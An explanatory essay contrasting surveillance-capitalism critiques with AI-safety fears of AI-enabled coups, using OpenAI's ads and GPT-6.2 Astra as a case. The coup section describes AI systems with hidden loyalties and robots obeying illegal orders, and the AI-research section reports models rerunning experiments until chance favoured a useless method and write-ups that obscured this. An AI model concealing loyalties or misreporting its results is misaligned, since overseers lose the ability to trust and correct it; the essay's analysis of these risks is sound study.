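# Surveillance capitalism and the concentration of power in AI companies

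## Two accounts of private power over data and AI

Shoshana Zuboff, a social psychologist at Harvard Business School, gave the name "surveillance capitalism" to an economic order in which companies record human behaviour, use the records to predict further behaviour, and sell the predictions. Zuboff and other critics of large technology companies hold that this trade gives a few firms power over people that is very hard to check. Many AI safety researchers instead fear that whoever controls the most capable AI systems could use them to take political control and keep it. Both groups warn about concentrated power, but it is less clear whether they are warning of the same thing. The answer matters for policy because limiting what companies may know about people would require different laws from limiting what they may build.

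Both groups have reason to worry about OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. More than 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT each week in October 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, and over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns on it since February. That was up from 20,000 in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. OpenAI also sells GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the most capable AI models that anyone can buy.

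A privacy critic would begin with how OpenAI picks the ads. OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that ads appear below ChatGPT's answers for users of the free plan and of Go, a cheap paid plan. OpenAI's software matches the current conversation against the advertisers' text and targeting choices, then ranks the candidate ads partly by relevance and partly by what advertisers bid. If the user has left personalisation on, the software can also use past chats, ChatGPT's stored memories of the user, and the ads they clicked or hid. Advertisers receive only totals, such as views and clicks. OpenAI keeps ads away from conversations about health and politics, and it says that ads do not influence the answers.

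These limits would do little to reassure a reader of Zuboff, who argues that power lies with the company that holds the records, whether or not it shares them. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned on the day the ads began. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Hitzig objected because users had told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs, creating "an archive of human candor that has no precedent", and not because of advertising as such. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* reports that Hitzig expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's rules and later ones to break them, as had happened at Facebook, because advertising revenue gives a company reasons to override its own promises. Less than a year of ads is not enough to test that forecast. The rules are still on OpenAI's help page, but that page is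 also most of the evidence available to outsiders.

A safety researcher would focus on the model rather than the ads. Rojas (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that reaches "High" for AI self-improvement on the company's own risk scale. The model also reaches "Critical", one level above High, for hacking. A company whose models do more and more of its research might get far ahead of every competitor, and a model that can break into computer networks is also a weapon.

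OpenAI also decides who gets to use its models. It at first limited the earlier GPT-6 Astra to businesses, according to *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026). It scrapped the October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model fell short of the company's safety standards in internal tests. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who writes about catastrophic AI risk, notes in the commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI also uses its new models internally. Holding back a faulty model is plainly the right decision to someone who fears that AI systems will escape human control, but it has a drawback for someone who fears that people will use AI to seize power, because it leaves a few insiders with a model that nobody else can use. Safety researchers call this exclusive access.

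OpenAI's ads and its most capable model mostly reach different customers. The company offered GPT-6.2 Astra to subscribers on ad-free plans. If it closed either business, the other would still alarm one of the two groups of critics.

### The two camps

The critics who start from data and corporate power are loosely called the ethics camp. The camp grew out of criticism of Google, Facebook and other platforms, and out of a longer tradition of privacy advocacy. Meredith Whittaker, a former Google researcher who became president of the foundation behind the encrypted messaging app Signal, describes the AI boom as the surveillance business continued by other means. She also co-founded the AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York. The institute's report *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) argues that AI gives companies a power that goes well beyond their wealth,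 and that companies use AI on people as much as people use it themselves. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the camp's academic wing to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. These scholars attribute harmful AI decisions to institutions that feed old inequities into new systems, whereas an engineer might blame a badly specified goal.

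The safety camp began instead by asking what would happen if a machine far more capable than humans pursued goals that humans had not intended. Roytburg and Miller trace this question to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei and five colleagues published in 2016, turned the worry into a list of technical problems, such as how to supervise a system whose work people cannot easily check. Effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good with limited resources, heavily influenced the field. Amodei now runs Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. Such close ties to AI companies are one reason some in the ethics camp distrust the safety camp.

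For most of its history, the safety camp feared the AI system itself. The fear that people would use obedient AI systems to seize power became prominent later. A model that does exactly what its owner wants would resolve the first fear but make the second more serious. Members of the camp still disagree about how power would become concentrated. Some expect a company's chief executive to seize it, and others expect a head of state to do so. Others think nobody would seize it, and expect economic forces to slowly shift power to whoever owns the machines.

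The labels are rough, and *Measuring the Machine* (2026) uses "AI-Ethics community" and "AI-Safety community" only for convenience, acknowledging that their concerns overlap. Brennan and colleagues thank both Whittaker and a member of the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models for serious dangers, for their contributions. Hitzig worked on safety guidelines at OpenAI and left over what was essentially a privacy complaint. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) warn in particular against the caricatures that all safety researchers put the far future first and that all ethics researchers deny what AI can do.

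Two studies give some evidence of how far apart the researchers are. Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 by their keywords and found that 83.1% of co-authorship links joined authors in the same category, although 51% of authors with at least two papers had published work that matched keywords from both fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model rate about 3,500 papers for how far each engaged with the other field. It classified 95.4% of them as disengagement and only 32 papers as outright confrontation, so researchers ignore each other far more often than they confront each other. Both studies cover only research papers, so they leave out Zuboff's book, AI Now's reports and Whittaker's speeches, where the argument about corporate power largely takes place.

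The public quarrel broke out in 2023, when prominent people began to warn that AI might threaten civilisation. *The A.I. safety debate isn’t just polarized* (Meyer, 2023) reported that Whittaker said in Berlin that June that there was "no evidence A.I. is on the brink of malevolent superintelligence", and that she suspected an attempt to draw attention away from bias, disinformation and mass surveillance. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument, which holds that money, talent and attention are finite, so whatever goes to speculative disasters does not reach the people whom AI harms now. The engineering side complained that calls for justice are too vague to build into a model. The two sides argued on social media, at conferences and through public wagers. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* observed that the factions differed in vocabulary, with one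 speaking of safety and another of ethics or integrity. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen agreed with many of the critics that the fear of extinction was unscientific, and concluded that everyone should build AI as fast as possible. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* argued that the quarrel suited the largest technology companies, which were lobbying over the European Union's AI law while their critics fought each other.

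The distraction argument is weaker when the feared disaster is a human seizure of power, because the companies Whittaker criticises are among those that might attempt it. Perhaps for that reason, the tone has softened in places. *The current AI strategic landscape*, a post on a discussion forum for effective altruists, describes safety researchers who now take up social problems they used to play down, and says the two camps could form a united front. Another post there, *We are fighting a shared battle*, suggests that all the key harms people fear from AI are instances of one phenomenon, the concentration of power. If that is right, the camps should want many of the same laws. However, a monopoly and a military junta both concentrate power but arise and end in different ways, so one remedy may not work for both.

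### Frontier developers, training and compute

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known examples. Such a model is a program whose behaviour depends on an enormous set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training starts with random numbers. The program repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text, and after each prediction a procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right answer more likely. After trillions of fragments, engineers train the model further on examples of good answers, on people's ratings and on tasks such as programming, where a computer can check the result. A frontier training run uses a vast number of specialised chips for weeks or months, and few companies can pay for one.

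Running the finished model also takes chips, because every answer requires a fresh calculation. Developers who sell access by the amount of text therefore charge for both the text a customer sends and the text the model produces. Rojas gives OpenAI's price for GPT-6.2 Astra as $8 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent and $40 per million produced. Compute means both the chips and data centres that do this work and the amount of calculation they perform. A company with more compute can train a more capable model and run more copies at once, which a safety researcher would see as a larger workforce.

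Compute also connects the two halves of the OpenAI case. Every question from a free user costs OpenAI money, and the company says that ads help pay for the infrastructure. In 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling". NYU Stern's *OpenAI’s New Business Model* (2026) links the change of course to internal documents that projected a loss of $14 billion by the end of 2026. The cost of compute can thus push an AI developer into advertising, and advertising can then pay for more compute. So far the second effect looks weak. According to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), ads were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year by late August, which is small beside the projected loss.

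### One danger or two

Both camps worry that concentrated power will last, but they may mean different things by "lock-in". Market lock-in means depending on a supplier or system because switching costs too much, as when a firm has built all its software around one developer's models. Political lock-in means that a distribution of power, or a set of values, can no longer be changed, either for a very long time or permanently.

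Whether the two camps describe the same danger depends on three questions, the first of which is whether the mechanism is the same. The kind of power Zuboff describes works by knowing people and steering what they do, so it needs many people to keep using the service. An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of state power by a small group that relies on advanced AI instead of human supporters, so the group does not need people's cooperation.

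A dominant advertising business may last for decades, but a competitor or a new law could still end its dominance. The safety camp's worst case is an arrangement that neither could end. Showing that either kind of power could become that permanent requires a separate argument.

The problems described by the two accounts may need different remedies. Data minimisation rules allow an organisation to collect and keep only the data it needs for a stated purpose. A strict version would stop OpenAI from choosing ads based on last month's conversations, but would probably leave GPT-6.2 Astra about as capable as it is now. A tight cap on compute might have prevented the development of GPT-6.2 Astra without affecting the ads. Wider access to the most capable models is harder to assess, because it would remove the insiders' advantage but also give many more people a strong hacking tool.

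## How surveillance capitalism turns recorded behaviour into power

Zuboff gives the fullest account of her theory in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), which opens by defining surveillance capitalism as a "new economic order that claims human experience as free raw material" (quoted in Grácio, 2024, *surveillance capitalism*). The raw material is any behaviour that a computer can record, from a typed question to a walk across town. Zuboff dates the practice to 2000 and 2001, when Google had a popular search engine but no good way to make money from it, and its investors were threatening to leave.

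### One search, from query to revenue

Suppose a woman types "heart racing can't sleep" into a search engine at three in the morning. The company needs those words to answer her, and knowing her language and country helps. It also records the time, her device, her rough location, the results she opened and how soon she came back from each. Some of this data improves the search engine. If most people who type those words come straight back from the top result, engineers can move it down the page. Zuboff accepts that use because people get a better service in return for their data. She calls the rest "behavioural surplus", meaning data about people beyond what the company needs to provide the service they are using. Google's engineers at first treated this surplus as waste.

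The company learns from the surplus it keeps that the woman had a bad night, but she does not learn what it has kept. For Zuboff, she has lost not only a secret but also the choice of whether to tell her doctor, her sister or nobody. Zuboff's New York Times essay *The Coup We Are Not Talking About* (2021) calls this choice an epistemic right, meaning a right concerning knowledge. She argues that no law protected it because nobody had threatened it on a large scale. Refusing to fill in a profile would not have helped the woman much. *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy?* (Zuboff, 2022) cites a 2003 Google patent application that covers inferring details people had left out, sometimes to protect their privacy.

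The company's software then turns the surplus into a prediction. Google's first great success was predicting the click-through rate, the share of people who see an advertisement and click on it. An invented example shows why this was worth so much. A mattress shop offers $2 for each click, and a maker of sleeping tablets offers $1. The software predicts that one in a hundred people like this woman will click on the mattress ad and four in a hundred on the tablet ad. On average, the mattress ad would earn 2 cents each time it is shown and the tablet ad 4 cents, so the company doubles its income by picking the lower bidder. It needs good records to predict this, which gives it an advantage over search engines with fewer users. It also holds an estimate about the woman that she cannot see or dispute.

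The tablet maker gets to reach a frightened person when she is most likely to buy. Interviewed by Angwin (2021) in *Understanding the Threat of “Surveillance Capitalism”*, Zuboff compared this trade to the futures markets in wheat, oil and pork bellies, except that the buyers are betting on what people will do. The advertiser in a search auction doesn't need to learn who the woman is, so most of the knowledge stays with the company running the auction.

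Other auctions leak much more data. When the woman opens a news site the next morning, software may broadcast details about her to many possible advertisers, who bid for the space on her screen before the page loads, a process called real-time bidding. Zuboff draws on research by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, which found nearly 400 categories for describing people in these broadcasts, including one for panic and anxiety disorders. Google alone sent such data to 4,698 firms in the United States. The auctions exposed the average American's online activity and location 747 times a day, and the average European's 376 times. Europe has much stricter data laws, so Zuboff takes the gap as a sign that regulation reduces the practice but doesn't end it.

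Google's revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004. Zuboff attributes this growth to behavioural surplus, but many more people were also using Google by then, and the figures do not separate the two causes. Google's revenue attracted imitators. Facebook hired Sheryl Sandberg, Google's head of online advertising, in 2008, and about a year later changed its privacy policy to make more of its users' data available. By 2016, according to a Facebook document that Zuboff cites, the company's AI system was producing more than 6 million predictions per second.

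Competition pushes companies to collect more data and more kinds of it, because they can predict behaviour better from a search history combined with location and heart-rate data than from a search history alone. A company can also make its predictions more reliable by steering people towards the behaviour it has predicted. One of Zuboff's examples is the phone game Pokémon Go, in which restaurants and shops paid to have players led to them. The revenue then helps to pay for the free apps and cheap gadgets that collect more data. For example, a watch can record a racing heart without its wearer typing anything.

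### From knowledge to government

A hospital also knows far more about its patients than they know about it. But the law limits what a hospital may do with that knowledge, and patients can often go elsewhere. Zuboff thinks people lack both protections online. She asks who knows, who decides who knows, and who decides who decides. In the search example, the company knows about the bad night and decides which advertisers may profit from it. US lawmakers have mostly left that decision to the company. Zuboff argues that people also cannot realistically leave, because nearly every way of taking part in economic, social and political life now depends on such services.

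Zuboff attributes the lack of regulation to more than slow lawmaking. US lawmakers were debating privacy legislation before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Afterwards, she argues, the intelligence agencies wanted the data companies were collecting, partly because the constitutional limits on the state did not apply to private firms. This shared interest led to what she calls the fusion scenario, in which corporate and state surveillance capacities are joined. The companies also spent heavily on lobbying, and nearly half of all US senators received contributions from Facebook, Google or Amazon in 2018.

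The same companies control much of what people read. Facebook earns more when people stay longer, whatever the content, and Zuboff argues that inflammatory falsehoods often keep them there longest. A Facebook researcher found that the company's recommendation tools accounted for 64% of the times people joined extremist groups. The company also exempted more than 100,000 politicians and officials from fact-checking. On 7 January 2021, the day after a crowd stormed the US Capitol, it blocked President Trump's account indefinitely. Even people who approve of that decision may find it alarming that a private company could make it. Facebook's power to do so came from its very large audience and did not require predicting anyone's behaviour.

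Zuboff's more distinctive claim is about "instrumentarian power", which works by knowing and shaping behaviour through digital systems, without violence. Unlike a totalitarian government, which threatens people with prison or death and wants them to believe in its cause, a company with this power does not care what people believe as long as they click, buy or turn up. Zuboff told Angwin that politicians can lease these systems and, with a small adjustment, use them for politics instead of commerce, as in the 2018 scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that used Facebook data for political campaigns. She also said that Trump's 2016 campaign had used online manipulation to persuade Black citizens not to vote. She was sure this had worked, but she cited no measurement of how many people the messages stopped from voting.

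The 2022 article divides the history into four stages, and what companies achieve in one stage makes the next possible. The table puts the article's terms into plainer words.

| What companies learn to do | What they come to govern | The harm to society |
|---|---|---|
| Turn human behaviour into a commodity | Who has a right to know about people's lives | Loss of privacy, and confusion about what is true |
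| Concentrate the computing and expertise that turn data into knowledge, including AI | Whose knowledge has authority | A widening gap between what people know and what companies know about them |
| Influence behaviour from a distance | How individuals and groups act | An artificially constructed reality |
| Dominate the systems on which everyone depends | How governments themselves govern | Weaker social bonds |

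Zuboff quotes Travis Kalanick, the founder of Uber, who told students that his company practised "regulatory disruption". A company enters a field governed by public law and, in practice, replaces the law with its own terms of service. She argues that a few companies that dominate a market can in this way come to rule parts of a society without being elected.

Her evidence for the last stage comes from the Covid-19 pandemic. Governments wanted phone apps that would warn people who had been near someone with the virus, and such apps could hardly work well without help from Apple and Google, whose software runs nearly all smartphones. The two companies set terms that kept the records of contacts on people's own phones, although some governments had wanted a central database. The episode is good evidence that companies can overrule elected governments, but it does little to show that surveillance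 gives them that power, because Apple and Google's power came from controlling the phones.

Zuboff's argument about labour is also close to the safety camp's fears. She argues that industrial companies needed masses of workers and customers, and that this gave ordinary people some leverage over the rich, which helped democracy to spread. General Motors employed 735,000 people in 1965, when its market value peaked. Google was worth more than twice as much at the end of 2016 and had never employed more than 75,000. Its main customers are also advertisers, not its users. An AI-enabled coup would take this independence from ordinary people much further, because its leaders could do without soldiers and officials too.

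### The "epistemic coup"

In the 2021 essay, Zuboff calls this process an "epistemic coup", a takeover of what people know and who may know it. Zuboff had written of a "bloodless coup from above" in an earlier newspaper article, but the essay appeared about three weeks after the attack on the Capitol, and its comparison with a real coup is deliberate. Zuboff describes four phases. First, companies claim the right to people's data. Second, a gap opens between what people can know and what companies can know about them. Third, companies amplify and target false information because it is profitable, and citizens lose the shared facts they need to govern themselves. Fourth, the companies' automated systems take over decisions that belong to democratic government. In early 2021, Zuboff placed the United States in the third phase.

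Zuboff means something different by "coup" than the safety researchers who warn of AI-enabled coups. The coup she describes has been under way for two decades, requires no plan beyond making money, and leaves the elected government in office while it loses the ability to govern, whereas an ordinary coup has a date, a plot and a new ruler. Most of it is also legal, which is her main complaint about the law. In these respects it looks more like the slow shift of power towards the owners of machines that other safety researchers expect than like an AI-enabled coup.

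Each kind of coup could still make the other easier. Zuboff argues that Trump's attempt to overturn the 2020 election depended on years of damage that social media companies had done, since people who cannot agree on who won an election are less able to defend the result. A group planning to seize power with advanced AI would benefit from the same confusion.

### Abolition, and what it means for AI

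Zuboff wants to abolish surveillance capitalism rather than reform it, because she thinks the harm begins when companies take the data, so rules about what they do afterwards come too late. She would outlaw the mass extraction of behavioural data and allow collection only where it respects fundamental rights and serves a public purpose. She would also ban the trade in predictions of human behaviour, as democracies have banned the trade in human organs. People could still choose to share data, for instance with researchers who study a disease.

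Under Zuboff's principle, the search engine could still answer the sleepless woman's question but could not keep it to improve its guesses about her. It is less clear whether the company could show her an ad for sleeping tablets based on that one query. The company would need no file on her to do so, but it would still be predicting what people like her will click and selling that prediction. A law would have to specify whether the principle forbids only keeping such records or also selling such predictions.

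In an interview with El País in December 2025, Zuboff described AI as a continuation of surveillance capitalism, and regulation as only a step towards abolishing the extraction. Her announced book on AI had not appeared by early December 2026. Profile Books, her British publisher, lists an untitled book by her for 18 March 2027, which may be the same one. The Swedish bookseller Akademibokhandeln describes it as a book about companies that sell predictions of behaviour in bulk, and what this has done to democracy.

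ChatGPT's advertising fits Zuboff's view well. When OpenAI's software uses last month's conversations to choose an ad, it is using behavioural surplus, and a conversation usually reveals more than a search. The sale of access to AI models fits less well, because a firm that pays to have OpenAI's model write software is buying the model's work, not a prediction about anybody. Zuboff's supporters could answer that developers again treated human experience as free raw material when they trained their models on what millions of people had written, often without asking. That is a fair complaint about how developers got their training data, but the power a model gives its owner depends on what it can do, which may have little to do with knowing any particular person.

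### Ordinary capitalism, or monopoly?

Evgeny Morozov, a writer on technology and politics, argues in a 2019 review of Zuboff's book in The Baffler that she has mistaken ordinary capitalism for a new kind. In his view, technology companies want long-term profits like any others, and they get them by outgrowing competitors, pushing costs on to other people and using political influence. They collect data and steer behaviour where this helps. *Capitalism's new clothes* (cristobalrn, 2021) summarises the review in Spanish, section by section.

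Amazon uses data from its Kindle reading devices both to recommend books and to sell advertising. Zuboff's distinction between improving a service and extracting a surplus cannot tell us which of these Amazon is after, while the pursuit of profit explains both. Uber lost billions of dollars a year, and investors kept funding it because they hoped it would defeat its competitors. Data was part of that plan but not its purpose. Morozov also finds Zuboff's reasoning circular, since she says that companies extract data because surveillance capitalism requires it but never shows that this requirement has replaced the ordinary pursuit of profit.

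Morozov noted in the review that a theory based on profit could still explain the digital economy if it moved from targeted advertising to cloud computing or AI. OpenAI's history supports this point, since the company sold subscriptions and access to its models for years before it showed any ads.

Zuboff argues that selling predictions puts pressure on companies, beyond the ordinary pursuit of profit, to record more of life and to intervene in it. A government can also ban a harmful practice even if people do it for ordinary reasons. Mill owners employed children for profit, and legislators outlawed child labour without replacing capitalism. Morozov's objection therefore does not defeat the case for Zuboff's ban, but it makes the ban look too narrow. New rights for users would not help Amazon's warehouse workers, or the people whose web pages Google indexes without paying them. Morozov wants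 social rights as well as individual ones, and faults Zuboff for ignoring proposals to own data in common. If he is right about motives, a company that lost its advertising business would look for another source of power, and could find one in AI.

Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital rights campaigner, shares Zuboff's alarm but thinks she has misunderstood where the power comes from. In his short 2020 book *How to destroy surveillance capitalism?*, he accuses her of believing what technology companies tell their advertisers. He argues that much of what looks like mind control is only a better way of finding people who already want something, as nappy sellers have always done by standing outside maternity wards. Tripling the response to an ad may still leave it below 1%. People also get used to tricks. Zynga, which made the once very popular game FarmVille, lost half its users within two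 years of its peak. Zuboff takes the companies' demand for data as proof of its value, but Doctorow suggests that they may need ever more of it because each new technique soon stops working.

Doctorow considers dominance a more lasting source of power. More than 86% of web searches went through Google when he wrote, so a false answer at the top of its results could mislead millions of people even if Google knew nothing about their weaknesses. In a summary published by Boing Boing (2020), he adds that when an industry shrinks to four or five companies, they can easily agree on the laws they want and can afford to lobby for them. Governments can also exploit dominance. Apple alone decides which apps run on an iPhone, so when the Chinese government wanted to deprive its citizens of privacy apps, it only had to order Apple to block them.

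Doctorow's main remedy is to break up the large companies. He also warns that laws requiring platforms to police their users can backfire, because only the largest can afford to comply. Zuboff had reservations about break-ups from the start, since ten surveillance capitalists might be no better than two. Her 2021 essay gives the example of Standard Oil, which the US Supreme Court split into 34 companies in 1911. Together they were worth more than the original, some became giants such as Exxon and Chevron, and all of them kept selling oil. Likewise, three smaller Googles would each still have an incentive to find out why the woman's heart was racing. Doctorow can reply that smaller companies would have less money for lobbying, which would make a privacy law easier to pass.

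Security expert Bruce Schneier (2020) concludes in *Cory Doctorow on The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* that surveillance and monopoly are both to blame. Doctorow's summary supports this conclusion. In it, he warns that the files companies keep on people could be used to compromise and silence anyone who opposes those in power. Such blackmail requires neither clever persuasion nor a monopoly, so breaking up the companies would not prevent it, but a ban on collecting the data might. That ban would still leave Google in control of search results and Apple in control of its app store.

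Doctorow still gives monopoly the most weight, and he doubts that AI will justify its costs. In *Digital life doesn't have to be this way*, Larkin (2026) reports on a Harvard talk in which Doctorow argued that people come to hate dominant services but struggle to leave them, so the companies constantly face the threat of a mass exodus. This power is much less secure than the kind Zuboff describes. If Doctorow is right, a law requiring Facebook to let people follow their friends from another company's app might weaken its hold on users sooner than a limit on its data would.

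## How control of advanced AI could become control of a state

The dominant companies Doctorow describes have to worry that their users will leave. Rulers have a similar weakness, because they depend on people who can refuse to help them. In October 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to fire the prosecutor investigating Watergate. Richardson resigned instead, and so did his deputy. A third official carried out the order, but public outcry forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor, and Nixon left office the following August.

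*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove a check on power. Even a dictator needs soldiers to use force, officials to run the government and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can disobey. Coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. If AI systems could do all these jobs and would obey one person, that person could take over a state without winning anyone's support.

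"AI-Enabled Coups", a paper published in April 2025, assumes AI far more capable than any that existed at the time. These systems would surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers. The paper identifies heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies as the most likely plotters. It does not estimate how many such people would want to seize power, and it says a plotter would probably begin with a much smaller goal.

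### Loyalty and access

Soldiers limit a general's power because the general has to persuade them. AI systems that replaced them might be loyal to one leader from the start. Davidson and colleagues do not expect this by default, because they think people would closely scrutinise military AI systems. But a head of state often commands the armed forces, and so has a respectable reason to demand their obedience. Engineers may also struggle to specify what an AI soldier should do when a president and a court disagree about the law. In one of their scenarios, an army rushing to match a rival trains its robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. The robots then obey some illegal orders, although nobody designed them for a coup.

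An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve its owner or the public while working for someone else. Researchers have already demonstrated simple forms of this concealment in experiments, although in 2025 Davidson and colleagues considered them easy to discover. They expect detection to become harder if the company that built a system is far ahead of its auditors. They worry most about company executives, because AI systems with a hidden loyalty could pass it on to later systems they help build, including some that an army might buy.

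Neither kind of loyalty would help a plotter much until governments and armies rely on AI. Exclusive access could become dangerous sooner, because it would give a few people sole use of a system that was the best in the world at hacking, strategy and weapons design. Davidson and colleagues expect fewer companies to have the most capable AI, and fewer people within each company to have access to it. The cost of developing a frontier model was growing 2.5-fold a year when they wrote, so fewer companies may be able to keep up, and a government might merge the leading efforts into a single project. Inside a company, many researchers now need the newest model to do their work. If AI systems took over the research, a few executives might be the only people who could use that model or who knew how capable it was.

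Each of these conditions makes the others easier to bring about. Suppose a chief executive replaces most of a company's researchers with AI systems that take orders only from the top. Few are left to object if the executive wants the next model to have a hidden loyalty. If the executive alone can use the best model, outside auditors have to search for that loyalty with weaker tools. The executive can also ask the model how to get an army to adopt it. A model with a hidden loyalty can reserve its best abilities for the executive, who then has exclusive access to them even if millions of people use the model.

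### From chips to a workforce

Davidson and colleagues estimate how many AI workers one company could command by 2030. They start with a projection from the research group Epoch AI that the largest company could have the equivalent of 100 million H100s, a widely used AI chip. Each H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a company might get 40% of that in practice. Together, the chips would perform 8 × 10²², or roughly 10²³, operations a second. Estimates of the human brain's computation range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Dividing 10²³ by these figures gives the equivalent of between one million and ten billion human workers.

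An AI system can also work all 8,760 hours of the year, while the average American works about 1,800, so each system does the work of almost five people. For comparison, research and development worldwide employs the equivalent of about 20 million full-time workers. The table adds a middle case to the two ends of the range.

| Operations per second in a human brain | AI workers the company could run | Equivalent in full-time human workers | Compared with the world's R&D workforce |
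|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 1 million | 5 million | A quarter |
| 10¹⁵ | 100 million | 500 million | 25 times |
| 10¹³ | 10 billion | 50 billion | 2,500 times |

The company could also run fewer AI workers at a higher speed. Running around the clock at a hundred times human speed, each would do 300 working days of thinking in a day, but the same chips could run only a hundredth as many workers as at human speed.

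Davidson and colleagues conclude that such a company could put "orders of magnitude" more labour into military research, hacking and strategy than the whole world does today. That is doubtful at the low end of their range, except in a small field such as hacking. They find the high end more plausible, partly because they think recent progress supports the lower brain estimates, and partly because they expect AI systems to find more efficient ways of running AI.

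The calculation also assumes that the company uses all its chips to run AI workers, and none to train new models or answer customers' questions. If it could use only a tenth of them for workers, every number of workers in the table would shrink tenfold. Uncertainty about how much computation the brain uses matters more, since the estimates differ by a factor of 10,000. But the most important assumption is that an AI system using as much computation as a brain would do the work of a top human expert. If that is false, dividing by the brain's computation does not give a number of workers. If a million AI systems each needed a human supervisor, the company would still need a very large staff, who could refuse to cooperate.

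Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six current models against something like this standard by giving them real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch set for an employee, not even Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. This suggests that a model can do very well on tests before it can replace the people who might refuse, though a failure in 2026 does not refute the estimate, which is for 2030.

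### AI that does AI research

A huge AI workforce would be less useful to a plotter if every rival had one too. Davidson and colleagues expect the leader in AI to pull ahead because AI systems that can do AI research would build better systems, which would do the research even faster. They cite Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that software improvements alone would bring three years' progress in the four months after AI fully takes over the research. In that case, a competitor four months behind would be as far behind the leader as GPT-2, an early and rather incoherent text generator, was behind ChatGPT.

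In 2026 researchers began to test whether AI can do this work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a better method for training models. Human researchers had recently published one, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, but neither AI model had seen it. After adjustment for slower training, Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until chance made a useless method look better, and neither write-up made this clear. Anyone using these models for research would have to check everything they reported.

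Newer models had probably seen the human method during training, but they still could not match it. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly rebuilding the published method without crediting it. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* gives similar evidence from two unpublished papers. AI agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute to answer each paper's central question. They did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' authors graded the results and rejected both.

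A month after Epoch's experiment, METR, a group that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, published very different evidence. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had gained points on an index of test scores 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8 times. The estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

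If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from both more chips and better methods. If each used to contribute half, and the supply of chips keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. But researchers also need chips to test their ideas, so extra labour brings diminishing returns. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the pace takes nine times as much labour. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, settles on roughly ten times, because faster researchers also use up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

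The same reasoning makes the estimate of ten billion workers less impressive than it sounds. If they were doing AI research, most of them would be waiting for chips to run their experiments, because the company would already be using its chips to run the workers.

METR's estimate strongly influenced the forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. They all now think that AI able to replace a team of the world's best AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of AI speeding up progress this much by November. Several simple extrapolations point to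 dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, but METR's estimate was the forecasters' biggest single reason for changing their minds, so their forecast is not independent support for it.

Epoch's experiment and METR's assessment can both be right, because Epoch tested whether AI can complete a research project alone, while METR studied a company where people and AI work together. If a model writes code very quickly but a person has to notice when its results are worthless, it could double a company's pace without replacing any of its researchers.

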